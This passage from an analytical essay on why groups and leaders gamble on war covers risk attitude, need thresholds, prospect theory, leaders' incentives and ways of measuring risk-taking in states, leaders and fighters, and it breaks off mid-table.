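A risk-averse side may also start a conflict because it expects the other to back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, model two risk-averse players who each control part of a territory. Either can challenge the status quo by sending its army to occupy a larger share, and it cannot then withdraw. If only one challenges, the other chooses whether to concede or fight. If both challenge at once, they fight. Each player knows its own cost of challenging but not its rival's.

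A defender's caution makes a challenge attractive. Suppose the sides are equally strong, moving first adds 10 percentage points to the challenger's chance of winning, and conflict lowers the defender's utility by 0.2. The defender's expected utility from resisting is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If its utility is the square root of its share, 4 percent of the territory gives it the same utility, so the challenger can demand 96 percent and expect to get it. A risk-neutral defender would accept no less than 20 percent. But both sides may reason this way. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of China and India, which both pushed troops into disputed mountains from 1958 and went to war in 1962, although neither had wanted a war.

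Conflict can become more likely in this model when it would cause greater losses, because the other side will then concede more and a challenger can gain more. A shift in strength can raise or lower the risk. When a much weaker side becomes slightly stronger, it challenges more often and the risk rises. Once it is strong enough, its rival becomes so reluctant to challenge that the risk falls again.

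Whether players are risk-averse or risk-seeking about land determines whether fear of a rival makes them more or less likely to challenge. When conflict does little damage and moving first is a large advantage, risk-averse players challenge because they fear that the other will, since losing land hurts them more than gaining the same amount helps. A risk-seeking player, for whom each additional piece of land is worth more than the last, would be more likely to challenge when it expected its rival not to. Reassurance can therefore keep the peace with a risk-averse rival, but it may lead a risk-seeking one to attack.

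## Finding out why an actor would prefer the gamble

Suppose two groups, each with 10 units of grain, attack the side that has 90, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. The two attacks look the same to an observer, but the reasons for them differ. One group, the gamblers, has an α of 0.85, above the attack threshold of 0.79. The other, the hungry group, has no taste for risk but needs 12 units to survive the winter, so it would certainly die if it stayed at home.

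The rich side could prevent the hungry group's attack with a small gift and the gamblers' attack with a credible threat. A gift of 2 units would give the hungry group enough to live on, so it would have no reason to risk a war. The gamblers would take the 2 units and attack anyway, and would stay at home only after a gift of about 9. A beaten attacker normally keeps 4 units. If the rich side could credibly threaten to take those as well, the gamblers would value the war at 9.3 units, less than the 10 they have in peace, and would stay at home. The hungry group would still attack, because it would starve even if it kept the 4 units.

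A forecaster who knows that a group gambles therefore still needs to know why.

### Needs that peace cannot meet

Biologists worked out the logic of the hungry group's choice for animals looking for food. Suppose a bird must eat at least 100 seeds by dusk to survive the night, and can feed in either of two patches that both yield 90 seeds on average. The yield has a standard deviation of 5 seeds in the steady patch and 20 in the variable one. If yields follow a bell curve, the bird has about a 2 percent chance of finding enough seeds in the steady patch and a 31 percent chance in the variable one. If both patches yielded 110 seeds on average, the bird would do better in the steady patch, where its chance would be 98 percent, compared with 69 percent in the variable one.

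This is the energy-budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens set out in 1981. An animal should prefer variable food when it expects to fall short of its needs, and steady food when it expects to have enough. The rule applies to options with the same average, but a need can also justify choosing an option with a lower average. A variable patch that yielded only 80 seeds on average would still give the bird a 16 percent chance of surviving.

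Similarly, the hungry group has a 10 percent chance of reaching its need threshold of 12 units if it goes to war and no chance if it stays at peace.

Guns do little to deter such a group. If the rich side holds 8.3 guns, the hungry group does best to spend all 10 of its units on guns. It then wins 55 percent of the time, and winning leaves it with 16.3 units, enough to live on. Thirty guns would deter any group that has no need threshold and an α below 0.9. The hungry group would still attack, because it would have a 25 percent chance of winning and ending up with exactly 12 units.

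*Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) builds a similar threshold into a model of theft. Anyone who ends a period with resources below zero suffers an extra penalty. In each period, a person has three options. Working alone leaves their resources unchanged. Cooperating with four others adds 0.2 units if none of them steals. Stealing from a cooperating group brings a gain of 5 units two times in three and a punishment of 10 units otherwise, so the average gain is zero.

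If we ignore the model's random fluctuations, a person at −2 units stays there by working alone and reaches at most −1.8 by cooperating. Theft offers a two-in-three chance of reaching 3 units, well above the threshold. If the theft fails, the person is below the threshold, as they would have been after working alone or cooperating.

Harsher punishment barely changes this choice. With a punishment of 20 units, theft loses 3.3 units on average, yet desperate people in the model still steal. Harsher punishment can even increase theft, because it leaves those who fail so far below the threshold that they have to keep stealing. Catching thieves more often works slightly better. If theft fails nine times in ten, people very close to the threshold gamble on cooperation instead, but those further below it keep stealing.

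Behavior just above the threshold helps distinguish this mechanism from a simple liking for risk. A need threshold makes the same person reckless below it and unusually timid just above it, whereas someone who simply likes risk would be bold in both positions. People just above the threshold avoid even cooperation, because one bad partner could push them under.

The rich can have a reason to gamble too. When de Courson and Nettle made theft profitable on average, both the poorest and the richest people in the model stole, while those in the middle did not. Punishment would have pushed people in the middle below the threshold, but the rich would have stayed above it. A forecaster who looks only for desperate attackers would miss attackers who can easily survive a defeat.

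People do seem to behave this way in games with a threshold. De Courson and Nettle cite earlier experiments in which players had to reach a set level to earn anything and took more risks when they were in danger of missing it. Radkani, Holton and colleagues (2023), in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, tested theft itself in small experimental societies and found that both desperation and inequality increased it. De Courson and Nettle are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check. They say the earlier experiments show that people understand a threshold when they meet one, but not that such thresholds are common in real life. The same limit applies to the 2023 study.

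Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. The political scientist James Scott described a "subsistence crisis level" that influenced the decisions of poor people in Southeast Asia. When the Eastern Cherokee, a Native American group with many poor households, began distributing casino royalties as unconditional income, young people in those households committed markedly fewer minor offences, with no change in the courts or policing. That fits the theory, but extra income could also reduce crime in other ways, such as by easing strain at home.

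De Courson and Nettle note that individual poverty accounts for much of the link between inequality and property crime, but less of the link between inequality and violence that isn't for gain. A later paper, *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, offers a candidate explanation for the difference. Its model assumes that violence makes a person look tough, which discourages thieves. People who are not desperate may then turn violent because their neighbors are. These assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, but it could have another cause.

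None of this evidence is about war, and an armed group's threshold is harder to find than a bird's. It might be the money the group needs to pay its fighters, which an observer would miss by counting only grain. The threshold may also depend on other people's wealth. De Courson and Nettle point out that rich countries define poverty by what counts as a normal life there, so the poverty line can rise as everyone else gets richer. If a side with 10 units judges its needs by comparison with a neighbor that has 90, it may be desperate even when it has more than enough to eat.

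### Peace as a certain loss

A group with enough to live on may still see peace as a loss. Suppose the side with 10 units used to have 15 and still regards the missing 5 as its own. Accepting peace means accepting that those 5 units are gone, and war is a chance to get them back.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and updated in 1992, describes how people make such choices. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which here is 15 units. A loss counts for more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. Each further unit gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, and this tends to make people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses. People also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.

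Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 estimates turn this into numbers. A gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. The weight on a probability p is

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For the unarmed war at one-in-ten odds, the formulas give these scores:

| Outcome | Change from 15 units | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
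| Peace | −5 | −9.3 | 1 | −9.3 |
| War, victory | +9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | +1.3 |
| War, defeat | −11 | −18.6 | 0.77 | −14.4 |

War scores −13.1 in total and peace −9.3, so the side keeps the peace. It does like risk in one sense, because it would choose a 63 percent chance of losing 10 units, and otherwise nothing, over a certain loss of 5, even though the gamble loses about 1.3 units more on average. But war would leave it 4 units worse off on average, and its willingness to gamble when facing losses is not strong enough for it to accept that.

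The reference point still matters a great deal at better odds. A risk-neutral side would attack if its chance of winning were above 30 percent. For a side that follows prospect theory, the cutoff depends on what it compares its situation with:

| Reference point | Lowest chance of winning at which it attacks |
|---|---|
| 10 units, what it has now | 55% |
| 15 units, what it used to have | 27% |
| 24 units, what a victory would bring | 14% |

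A side that has accepted its present position is much more cautious than a risk-neutral one. A side that still compares its position with a better past loses that caution, but is only slightly more willing to gamble than a risk-neutral side. At one-in-ten odds, no reference point leads this side to attack, so a past loss cannot by itself explain a war at long odds. It could explain why a side with a 40 percent chance of winning attacks when a similar side, content with the same 10 units, does not.

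Foreign policy scholars have used prospect theory mainly to explain particular decisions. Rose McDermott, for example, classed President Eisenhower's lies about U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union as risk-seeking and his decision to keep the United States out of Suez as cautious. Jack Levy, another leading advocate of the theory, came to have reservations because national leaders almost never face the kind of choice given to laboratory subjects, between two clear options with stated values and odds.

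O'Neill thinks the problem is more basic than measurement, because the same person can be risk-seeking or risk-averse depending on the scale used to measure the outcome. He describes an investor who invests $10,000 for ten years at an unknown interest rate and whose utility is that rate raised to the power of 1.5. The investor is risk-seeking about the interest rate but, at rates above about 6 percent, risk-averse about the final sum of money. Dollars and percentages at least have equal steps, but most foreign policy decisions involve a mixture of aims that do not. O'Neill argues that calling a leader risk-averse or risk-seeking about them is meaningless.

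However, O'Neill shows that the same claim about gains and losses can be derived without equal steps, using a theory of choice by the psychologist R. D. Luce and a different definition of risk attitude. The objection is also weaker when a conflict is about land, cattle or grain, which people can count. For a forecaster, choosing the reference point is the greater practical difficulty. An analyst who can choose 10, 15 or 24 units as the reference point after an attack can make the theory fit almost any war that had a reasonable chance of success. The evidence for the reference point therefore has to come from before the attack.

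### Leaders who do not pay for defeat

All of these calculations treat a group as one person who decides and then lives with the result. In practice, the leader who orders an attack may lose much less from its failure than everyone else does.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, studied a leader who knows more than the voters about how a foreign intervention is likely to go. Voters also can't tell whether the leader is adventurous or timid, so they have to judge by results. "Gambling for resurrection" means that a leader who expects to lose office has little to lose from a risky war and may save a career by winning it.

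A leader who fears removal may prefer the gamble for the same reason a hungry actor does. Suppose the supporters of the side with 10 units will remove any leader who leaves them with fewer than 12. The leader is certain to be removed under peace but has a 10 percent chance of staying in power by going to war, so the leader attacks, even though the supporters lose 4 units on average.

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that this can happen even when voters know everything the leader knows. Their leader cares only about staying in office and has no taste for risk. Suppose 200 people decide the leader's fate by majority, and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of whatever is in dispute. With a 40 percent share, the leader has about a 0.2 percent chance of surviving. With 60 percent, the chance is above 99 percent. Now offer the leader a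 gamble with a two-in-three chance of a 60 percent share and a one-in-three chance of nothing. The average share is still 40 percent, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about two in three. (Goemans and Fey's own formula overstates how much the vote would vary and gives 8 and 61 percent, but the conclusion is the same.)

A secure leader has the opposite incentive, because a gamble could only put that security at risk. This answers Fearon's point that leaders who always like risk should be rare, since Goemans and Fey's argument requires only that leaders gamble when they are in trouble.

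Whether the two sides can settle depends on what both leaders need. Suppose one leader needs half of the disputed goods to stay in office and the second needs two-thirds. No division keeps both in office, so the one in danger gambles. If the second leader needed only 40 percent, one deal could keep both in office. In the model, though, only one side can make offers. If that side's leader is the one in danger, the result is war even when a suitable division exists. This seems to come from the model's rules more than from anything about leaders.

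Goemans and Fey's main example is Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant attacking neutral ships too. Germany's leaders thought they would probably lose a long war. They also believed they needed large gains to reward the population for its sacrifices, because the alternative was political reform that would have taken away the ruling class's privileges. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate, but they might also bring the United States into the war. Britain's leaders knew Germany was likely to resume these attacks and still offered terms they expected Germany to refuse. They were confident of winning, and they could reward their own workers with the vote.

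The German records are evidence against simple overconfidence as the explanation. The day before the decision, Hindenburg, the army's commander, summed up a meeting of the military leaders by saying, "We count upon war with America." The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, called the plan an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked in reply where Germany would be by autumn without the submarines.

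Some of this testimony comes from memoirs written after the defeat, when the writers had reason to claim they had seen the dangers. There was also some optimism, since the navy promised to weaken Britain enough to make it negotiate before American help could arrive. Goemans and Fey picked the case because it suited their argument, and the decision widened a war instead of starting one. They suggest that the same reasoning may explain Japan's attack on the United States in 1941.

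A leader may also gamble because victory benefits the leader more than the country. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure this as political bias, the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a ratio of 1 is unbiased.

Suppose war costs each country a fifth of its wealth, the winner takes half of the loser's original wealth, and a country's chance of winning equals its share of the total. A country with 10 units of wealth that fights one with 90 would have 8 on average after the war. A leader who owns a tenth of the poor country's wealth but would get 15 percent of the spoils has a bias of 1.5. This leader would have 1 unit in peace and an average of 1.025 after a war, so the leader attacks even though war makes the country poorer on average. At these values, the poor country's leader wants war if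 the bias is above about 1.44, and the rich country's leader wants it only if the bias is above 5.

Political bias has the same effect as an expectile. Suppose a leader's share of any gain over peace is B times the leader's share of any loss. In the unarmed grain war, the expected gain is 1.4 units and the expected shortfall is 5.4, so the leader attacks if B is above 5.4/1.4, or about 3.9. This is the same as the weight on gains relative to losses at the attack threshold of α = 0.79. A forecaster who estimated α from such a leader's decisions would wrongly conclude that the leader attacked because of a liking for risk, rather than because of how the leader's side shares out gains and losses.

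A small payment is often enough to stop such leaders from going to war, at least if they can be trusted to keep their word. In the example with a bias of 1.5, the rich country would have to pay less than a fifth of a unit to prevent the war. At a bias of 3 it would have to pay 2.3 units, and this larger payment gives citizens a reason to want an aggressive leader. Jackson and Morelli show that when such payments are possible, at least one of two countries will choose a biased leader. If the countries don't know each other's wealth when they choose, the result can be a war that neither population wants.

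The best evidence that officials respond to their own share of the losses comes from the United States Congress. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared legislators with draft-age sons to legislators with daughters of the same age during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription. This is a substantial drop, since legislators voted in favor about 58 percent of the time on average (Tufts Now, *How personal interest sways politicians votes*, 2024). Support recovered once the son was too old for the draft. Since parents rarely choose a child's sex, other differences between the legislators are unlikely to explain the result. However, these votes were about how to fill an army, which is a different decision from whether to start a war.

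Goemans and Fey cite work by Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, and by Chiozza and Goemans, showing that a war's outcome can affect how long leaders stay in power. Whether a leader gambles on war depends on how much worse defeat would be than an unpopular peace. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to the leader and losing it peacefully is worth 0. If war offers a one-in-ten chance of staying in office, the leader gambles only if defeat is no worse than −1/9. Long-shot gambles should therefore be rare if leaders who lose wars usually face prison or death while those who lose office peacefully retire quietly. A country that punishes both equally removes this restraint.

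Leaders also need people who are willing to fight. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* (Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik, 2017) covers wars between villages or chiefdoms in which each man decides for himself whether to join. Higher-ranking men get larger shares of their group's resources, and how steeply the shares fall with rank can vary. In a group of 100 where each man takes a tenth of whatever those above him have left, roughly half the men get almost nothing. These men have little reason to defend the existing order. In the model, more equal groups are therefore more likely to defeat less equal ones, even when the less equal group is stronger overall.

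A leader who keeps most of the gains may want a war more than anyone else but have trouble raising an army. The model also suggests that a poorer but more equal group can have good reason to expect victory when it attacks a richer, more despotic one. A forecaster who compares only total strength could also mistake such an attack for a gamble. Pandit and colleagues leave out the attackers' casualties and other losses from war, so their model makes war look more likely than it is. They also consider only attacks that succeed, so the model cannot explain why a side would start a war it expects to lose.

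### Telling the explanations apart

Overconfidence is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a risk-neutral group that wrongly believed it had a 39 percent chance of winning would value the unarmed war as highly as the gamblers do. Probability weighting in prospect theory makes overconfidence and risk-seeking even harder to tell apart. O'Neill notes that some writers describe people who underestimate the chance of a loss as risk-seeking, although underestimating it looks more like a mistake than a preference.

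The explanations do predict different reactions to changes. In the next table, the group in each row has 10 units and would attack at one-in-ten odds. The columns show whether it would still attack after each change. The new leader in the last column shares equally in gains and losses and can't lose office over the result. Prospect theory has no row because, with the 1992 estimates, it does not predict an attack at these odds.

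| Reason for attacking | Gift of 2 units | Threat to take everything after a defeat | Proof of the true odds | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group likes risk (α of 0.85) | Attacks | Peace | Attacks | Attacks |
| The group needs 12 units | Peace | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| The leader needs 12 units to stay in office | Peace | Attacks | Attacks | Peace |
| The leader has a political bias of 5.7 | Attacks | Peace | Attacks | Peace |
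| The group believes its chance is 39 percent | Attacks | Peace | Peace | Attacks |

No two rows are the same, so in principle these four changes are enough to identify the cause. In practice, several causes can occur together, as when a hungry group has an insecure leader who also overrates its army. Forecasters also can't make the changes themselves, but they can look for similar ones in a group's past, such as a good harvest, a harsher policy toward captured fighters or a change of leader. If raids stopped after the harvest and resumed when the grain ran out, need is a better explanation than taste.

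Leaders' private messages before an attack are the most direct evidence about overconfidence. If they expect to lose and attack anyway, they have not overestimated their chances, and the forecaster can look for a need, a leader whose office is at stake, or a real taste for risk. Private confidence is harder to interpret, because an official who wants a war has a reason to exaggerate the chances of winning even in internal papers. Armed groups often leave no such papers.

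How a group arms is easier to observe. Against a rich side with 8.3 guns, the hungry group spends all 10 of its units on guns because it can't survive unless it wins. The gamblers buy only about 5.3 guns and keep the rest as grain, accepting a 39 percent chance of winning instead of 55. A group that overestimates its odds to the same degree would also buy about 5.3, so we can't tell from the size of the force whether a group likes risk or has misjudged its odds. The size of the force can help identify desperation, since a group that sells its cattle and eats its seed grain to field every possible fighter probably needs to win.

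## Measuring the risk attitude of states, leaders and fighters

A forecaster needs a measure of a group's risk attitude, preferably from before the attack, because the size of the group's army does not show whether it likes risk. Researchers have tried to infer risk attitude from states' alliances, leaders' biographies and fighters' choices in lottery games. All of these methods require knowing what a risk-neutral choice would be, which nobody can specify for many political goals.

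### Risk attitude needs a scale

Grain comes in equal units, so the average outcome of a gamble over grain has a clear meaning. O'Neill objects that most political goals lack such units, and assigning numbers to a goal does not always create them. For instance, a rise in IQ from 60 to 70 is not equal in any clear sense to a rise from 130 to 140. Without equal units there is no meaningful average outcome, so nobody can say whether a government took more risk than the average would justify.

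The same person can seem risk-seeking on one sound scale and risk-averse on another. In O'Neill's example, an investor with $10,000 to put away for ten years prefers a coin toss between interest rates of 5 and 15 percent to a sure 10 percent. Measured in interest rates, this choice seems risk-seeking. The toss would leave the investor with either $16,289 or $40,456, an average of $28,372. Yet the investor would rather have a sure $28,000 than the toss, which seems risk-averse when outcomes are measured in dollars.

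O'Neill points out that the investor wants money in order to spend it on a vacation, and the number of days it buys need not rise in proportion to the amount. Measuring outcomes in vacation days, a third scale, could therefore reverse the result again. Risk attitude in this sense depends on both the person and the scale. An attack threshold of 0.79 has a definite meaning for raiders who want only grain, but if they also want revenge or prestige, its meaning depends on how the analyst converts those into grain.

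### Definitions that need no units

O'Neill offers two replacements. The first compares actors with each other instead of with a neutral standard. Suppose two leaders both prefer victory to peace and peace to defeat, but Leader A would go to war with at least a 20 percent chance of victory, while Leader B would need at least 40 percent. Leader A is more risk-seeking than Leader B, whether or not either is risk-seeking in an absolute sense. With more than three outcomes, the analyst plots B's utility for each outcome against A's, and B is less risk-seeking if the points form a concave curve.

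This comparison does not show whether a leader likes risk or dislikes peace. Leader A, for example, may accept a 20 percent chance because A's people are starving.

O'Neill thinks the relative trait is real because it shows up in studies of ordinary people. Researchers have asked college students what chance of success they would require before advising someone to leave a secure career in medicine for music, and have given business executives fictional memos about risky decisions. The answers were related to impulsiveness, age and position in the company. But people were consistent only within one type of risk, such as physical, emotional or monetary, so a general who is careful with money may not be careful with soldiers' lives.

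The other definition applies to an actor with two separate aims, and it doesn't require measuring them in a common unit. O'Neill's example is a sports car and a speedboat. One gamble gives you both or neither, with equal chances. The other gives you exactly one, chosen by a coin flip. Either way you have a 50 percent chance of getting the car and a 50 percent chance of getting the boat. Someone who prefers both-or-neither is risk-seeking, and someone who would rather be sure of getting one is risk-averse.

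Luce's theory of choice, which O'Neill combines with this definition, has a formula for the value of two good things together:

u(x and y) = u(x) + u(y) − u(x)u(y)/C,

where C is a positive constant. If C is 1 and the car and the boat are worth 0.5 each, the two together are worth 0.75. The both-or-neither gamble is then worth 0.375, less than the 0.5 from being sure of one, so the actor is risk-averse. For two losses, the sign of the last term changes, and the actor would rather risk both than accept one for certain. This is how O'Neill recovers prospect theory's claim about gains and losses.

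The same definition can reveal an assumption that a theory's creators may not have noticed. Morgan and Palmer's theory of foreign policy gives each state two goals, keeping itself secure and promoting its other aims. It calculates the state's utility by raising the level of each goal to a power and multiplying the results. In the simplest case, utility is the product of the two levels. If each level can be 1 or 2, an even chance of both being 2 or both being 1 is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, while the certainty of one being 2 and the other 1 is worth 2, so the state prefers the gamble. O'Neill shows that every state in this theory is risk-seeking, whatever the exponents.

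Several familiar claims still make sense in a weaker form. Britain and France may have been more willing to take risks over Suez than the United States, which stayed out, even if "risk-seeking" has no absolute meaning in that case. President Carter may have become more willing to take risks when he let the Shah of Iran into the United States. Fearon's theorem keeps its meaning because territory comes in equal units, though its implications for other disputes are less clear. Levy's claim that leaders take "excessive" risks after losing territory, reputation or support no longer makes sense, because there is no expected value to compare those risks with.

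### States and their alliances

The outcomes of war have no natural scale, so Bueno de Mesquita's 1981 theory of war assumed that defeat, peace and victory are equally spaced. It classifies leaders as risk-averse if their utility for peace is more than halfway up from their utility for defeat to their utility for victory. O'Neill objects that this classification depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes.

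A leader who values defeat at 0, peace at 0.6 and victory at 1 counts as risk-averse. If defeat is split into a bad defeat worth 0, an ordinary one worth 0.2 and a narrow one worth 0.4, the narrow defeat becomes the middle of five outcomes. Its utility is below one half, so the same leader now counts as risk-seeking. A 1994 version of the measure by the political scientist James Morrow, which uses the median outcome, has the same problem.

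Bueno de Mesquita (1985), in *The War Trap Revisited*, built risk attitude into the curvature of each state's utility function. The underlying index defines a state's insecurity as the sum of what every other state would expect to gain from attacking it, and compares this sum with the highest and lowest values the state could have had with different alliances. If insecurity could range from 2 to 10 and is actually 4, the state is three-quarters of the way from its least safe position to its safest and counts as fairly risk-averse.

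Bueno de Mesquita reported that the revised theory explained a substantial part of why some threats escalate to violence and others end peacefully. Researchers can get the scores for every state since 1816 from EUGene, a program described in Penn State's *Collaborative Research on the Expected Utility Theory of War*. In *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002) applied the index to countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. Democracies scored as risk-averse, while states moving from autocracy to democracy scored as more willing to take risks than states with stable governments.

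A safe set of alliances is weak evidence that a state is cautious. O'Neill points out that a policy the state chose for other reasons may happen to put it close to its safest position. A democracy with friendly, powerful neighbors could score as risk-averse even if its leaders never thought about danger. Morrow developed the index further in 1987, but O'Neill's objection also applies to that version.

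The index could also mislead a forecaster just before a war. A state that plans to attack has good reason to secure its other borders by treaty first, as Germany did with the Soviet Union in August 1939, and such a treaty would make the state look more cautious. The index cannot be calculated for armed groups that sign no formal alliances.

In *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992) studied pairs of rival great powers from 1816 to 1975. They found that uncertainty in the international system affected who started disputes differently depending on how willing decision-makers were to take risks. They also found that arms races and power transitions mattered, but nuclear weapons had no systematic effect.

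According to its record, the dataset *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (1995) measures risk attitudes using the findings of prospect theory. In effect, this assigns decision-makers an attitude based on their circumstances, without observing the attitude itself. A power that starts more disputes after a setback may have become more willing to take risks, or it may simply have something to win back.

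O'Neill instead objects that their theory treats a state as risk-averse if it avoids choices with unclear odds. Psychologists call this ambiguity aversion, and several experiments have found no correlation between it and risk aversion. A raider may hate not knowing the odds but willingly take a known one-in-ten chance.

### Leaders and their biographies

A country's alliances rarely change immediately when its leader does, so an index based on alliances can easily miss the difference between a cautious leader and a bold successor. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) instead coded the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They compared these backgrounds with records, ending in 2001, of which states started militarized disputes, a category that includes threats as well as fighting.

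The raw comparison, with roughly one observation per leader per year, looks like this:

| Leader's background | Observations in which the state started a dispute |
|---|---|
| No military service | 14% |
| Combat experience | 22% |
| Former rebel | 22% |
| Military service without combat | 24% |

After Horowitz and Stam controlled for the state's power, its form of government, recent challenges from other states and several other factors, combat experience made no clear difference. They report that military service without combat raised the chance of starting a dispute by 55 percent, and having been a rebel raised it by 58 percent. Leaders who had served without combat were also more likely to start wars, but the result for former rebels was not statistically significant.

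The 55 percent increase seems too high, because the coefficient in the main model multiplies the odds by about 1.46, and a probability cannot rise by a larger proportion than its odds. From a base of 14 percent, that coefficient would raise the chance to about 19 percent, and the one for rebels would raise it to about 21 percent. Most of the effect of service without combat comes from very autocratic states. In a version of the model that separates out these states, such service adds about 15 percentage points in them and about one point elsewhere.

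Horowitz and Stam tested whether their results arose only because dangerous times bring soldiers to power. They controlled for recent threats to the country, and also looked at leaders who came to office in the ways closest to random. Their results held in both cases.

Only the result for rebels is about a taste for risk. Rebellions usually fail and the losers often suffer badly, so Horowitz and Stam reason that people who choose to lead one must be unusually willing to gamble. That is plausible, but every former rebel in the data later ran a country, and such a person may have concluded that risky ventures succeed more often than they seem to. Horowitz and Stam suggest that leaders who served in the military without fighting are comfortable with using armies but know less about the costs of war, which is closer to a mistake about costs than to a liking for risk.

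Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force*, combine biographical facts into one score for each of 2,965 leaders. They borrow a method from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from right and wrong answers. Each biographical fact plays the part of an exam question, and the probability that a leader has a given characteristic is

1 / (1 + e^(−b(θ − a))).

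Here θ (theta) is the leader's willingness to use force, a is how hawkish a leader must be before the characteristic becomes likely, and b is how sharply it separates hawks from doves. The basic version uses 11 characteristics, including combat experience, a military career, time as a rebel and taking power irregularly. Hitler and the Dalai Lama anchor the two ends of the scale.

A second version adds political orientation and psychological traits. *Add Estimates of Leader Willingness to Use Force to Leader-Year Data*, a software guide, recommends this version because it performed best in Carter and Smith's tests. But Carter and Smith had psychological scores for only 42 leaders and party positions for 398, and the range of the resulting scores is almost the same in both versions. Moving from the most dovish leader to the most hawkish raises the chance of starting a conflict from about 3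 to about 6 percent.

The scores do not fit well with Horowitz and Stam's finding that leaders who had served in the military without fighting were more likely to start a dispute than those who had fought. A leader who fought in a war and won it has at least three of the 11 characteristics (military service, combat and victory), while one who served without fighting may have only two. The combat veteran therefore tends to score as more hawkish.

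Willingness to use force also depends on more than a taste for risk. A cautious leader who expects to win a war easily and with few losses may be very willing to fight. Nobody can convert these scores into an α to compare with an attack threshold.

Studying leaders' personalities is a more direct way to measure their risk attitude. The dissertation *Who Ups the Ante?* compares American presidents' personality traits with their uses of force and their escalation of crises. Horowitz and Stam cite Gallagher's finding that leaders who are open to new experiences and seek excitement take more risks in office. But the United States has had fewer than fifty presidents, so a study of them can detect only large effects.

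### Explaining an attack by the attack

If the side with 10 units launches the unarmed attack, the model implies that its α is above 0.79, provided that it knows the odds and wants only grain. Using that estimate to explain the same attack would be circular. An α inferred from a side's decision whether to attack will always fit that decision, so no war could count against the theory. The explanation is testable only if α is estimated from something other than the attack.

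Carter and Smith criticize some earlier indicators for depending on leaders' participation in conflicts. The larger versions of their own measure, which use 36 characteristics, have a milder form of this problem. Because it is not obvious whether being a lawyer, an orphan or a parent of many children should make a leader more hawkish, they checked how each characteristic correlated with starting disputes and reversed the coding where the correlation was negative. They reversed 14 characteristics, so not being an orphan counts as a sign of hawkishness. A score built this way will predict disputes to some extent in the data used to build it. The 11-characteristic versions avoid this problem, except in the choice of Hitler as an anchor.

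Using rebel experience to measure a leader's risk attitude raises a subtler problem. Having fought as a rebel may be very useful for forecasting whether a leader will start a dispute in office, but it does not show that a taste for risk led them to do either.

### Lotteries in a war zone

Games with real money avoid this circular reasoning, because people choose between gambles that have nothing to do with the war. *Risk tolerance during conflict* (Mironova, Mrie and Whitt 2019) reports one such game, played with 232 Syrians in 2013 and 2014. The participants included rebel fighters and civilians in Aleppo and Idlib, and refugees in Turkey. *Norms and Attitudes in the Midst of Civil War* (Mironova and Whitt 2014) describes the first 200 interviews, with about 80 civilians, 70 fighters and 50 refugees. The sample was small because the work was dangerous.

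People in rebel-held Aleppo, civilians as well as fighters, tolerated significantly more risk than Syrians elsewhere. The result is therefore at least as much about who stays in a besieged city as about who fights. Mironova and colleagues favor the explanation that cautious people leave if they can, while those who stay strongly believe they can affect what happens.

A related paper, *Fight or Flight in Civil War?* by Mironova, Mrie and Whitt, tests a range of explanations on more than 300 fighters, civilians and refugees. One of its hypotheses was that fighters would tolerate the most risk and refugees the least, but it ends up stressing other explanations, strong ties to one's own group and grievances against the other side. Refugees wanted revenge far less and were more willing to negotiate.

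Recent evidence from Ukraine supports the idea of sorting. In *Risk Preferences and the Willingness to Relocate to Danger*, Kudlyak, Lobozynska and colleagues (2026) asked households in 2024 how much extra pay they would need to move to Kharkiv, near the front, or to Kyiv, which was less dangerous. The odds of being willing to move to Kharkiv were roughly half as high for the most risk-averse people as for the most risk-tolerant. For example, if 40 percent of the most tolerant would go, about 25 percent of the most averse would. Risk tolerance mattered much less for Kyiv, so the Kharkiv result probably does not just reflect a willingness to move. Risk tolerance seems to carry over to physical danger, at least in people's answers about a hypothetical move.

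Neither study shows that anyone likes risk enough to start a war at long odds. The Aleppo team used a variation of the Eckel-Grossman game, in which people pick one gamble from a short list. In a common version, the safest option pays 28 for certain, and the later ones offer an even chance of a low or a high amount. The fifth pays 12 or 60 and the sixth pays 2 or 70. Both average 36, so anyone with an α above one half takes the sixth. People with an α of 0.51 and 0.85 would both take it, although only the second is above the attack threshold of 0.79. A group could also score as unusually tolerant even if everyone in it was mildly risk-averse.

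To test the threshold, researchers would have to offer much worse bets, such as a choice between a sure $50 and a one-in-five chance of $100. They would also have to test the people who decide to start wars, and the fighters researchers can reach rarely make that decision.

### Violence changes the measurement

Researchers have mostly measured fighters' risk attitudes after the fighting began, when violence may already have changed those attitudes. Findings from field studies differ on whether violence makes people more or less willing to take risks.

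| Place | Who | Comparison | Willingness to take risks after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Villagers | Villages with more or less exposure to fighting | Higher |
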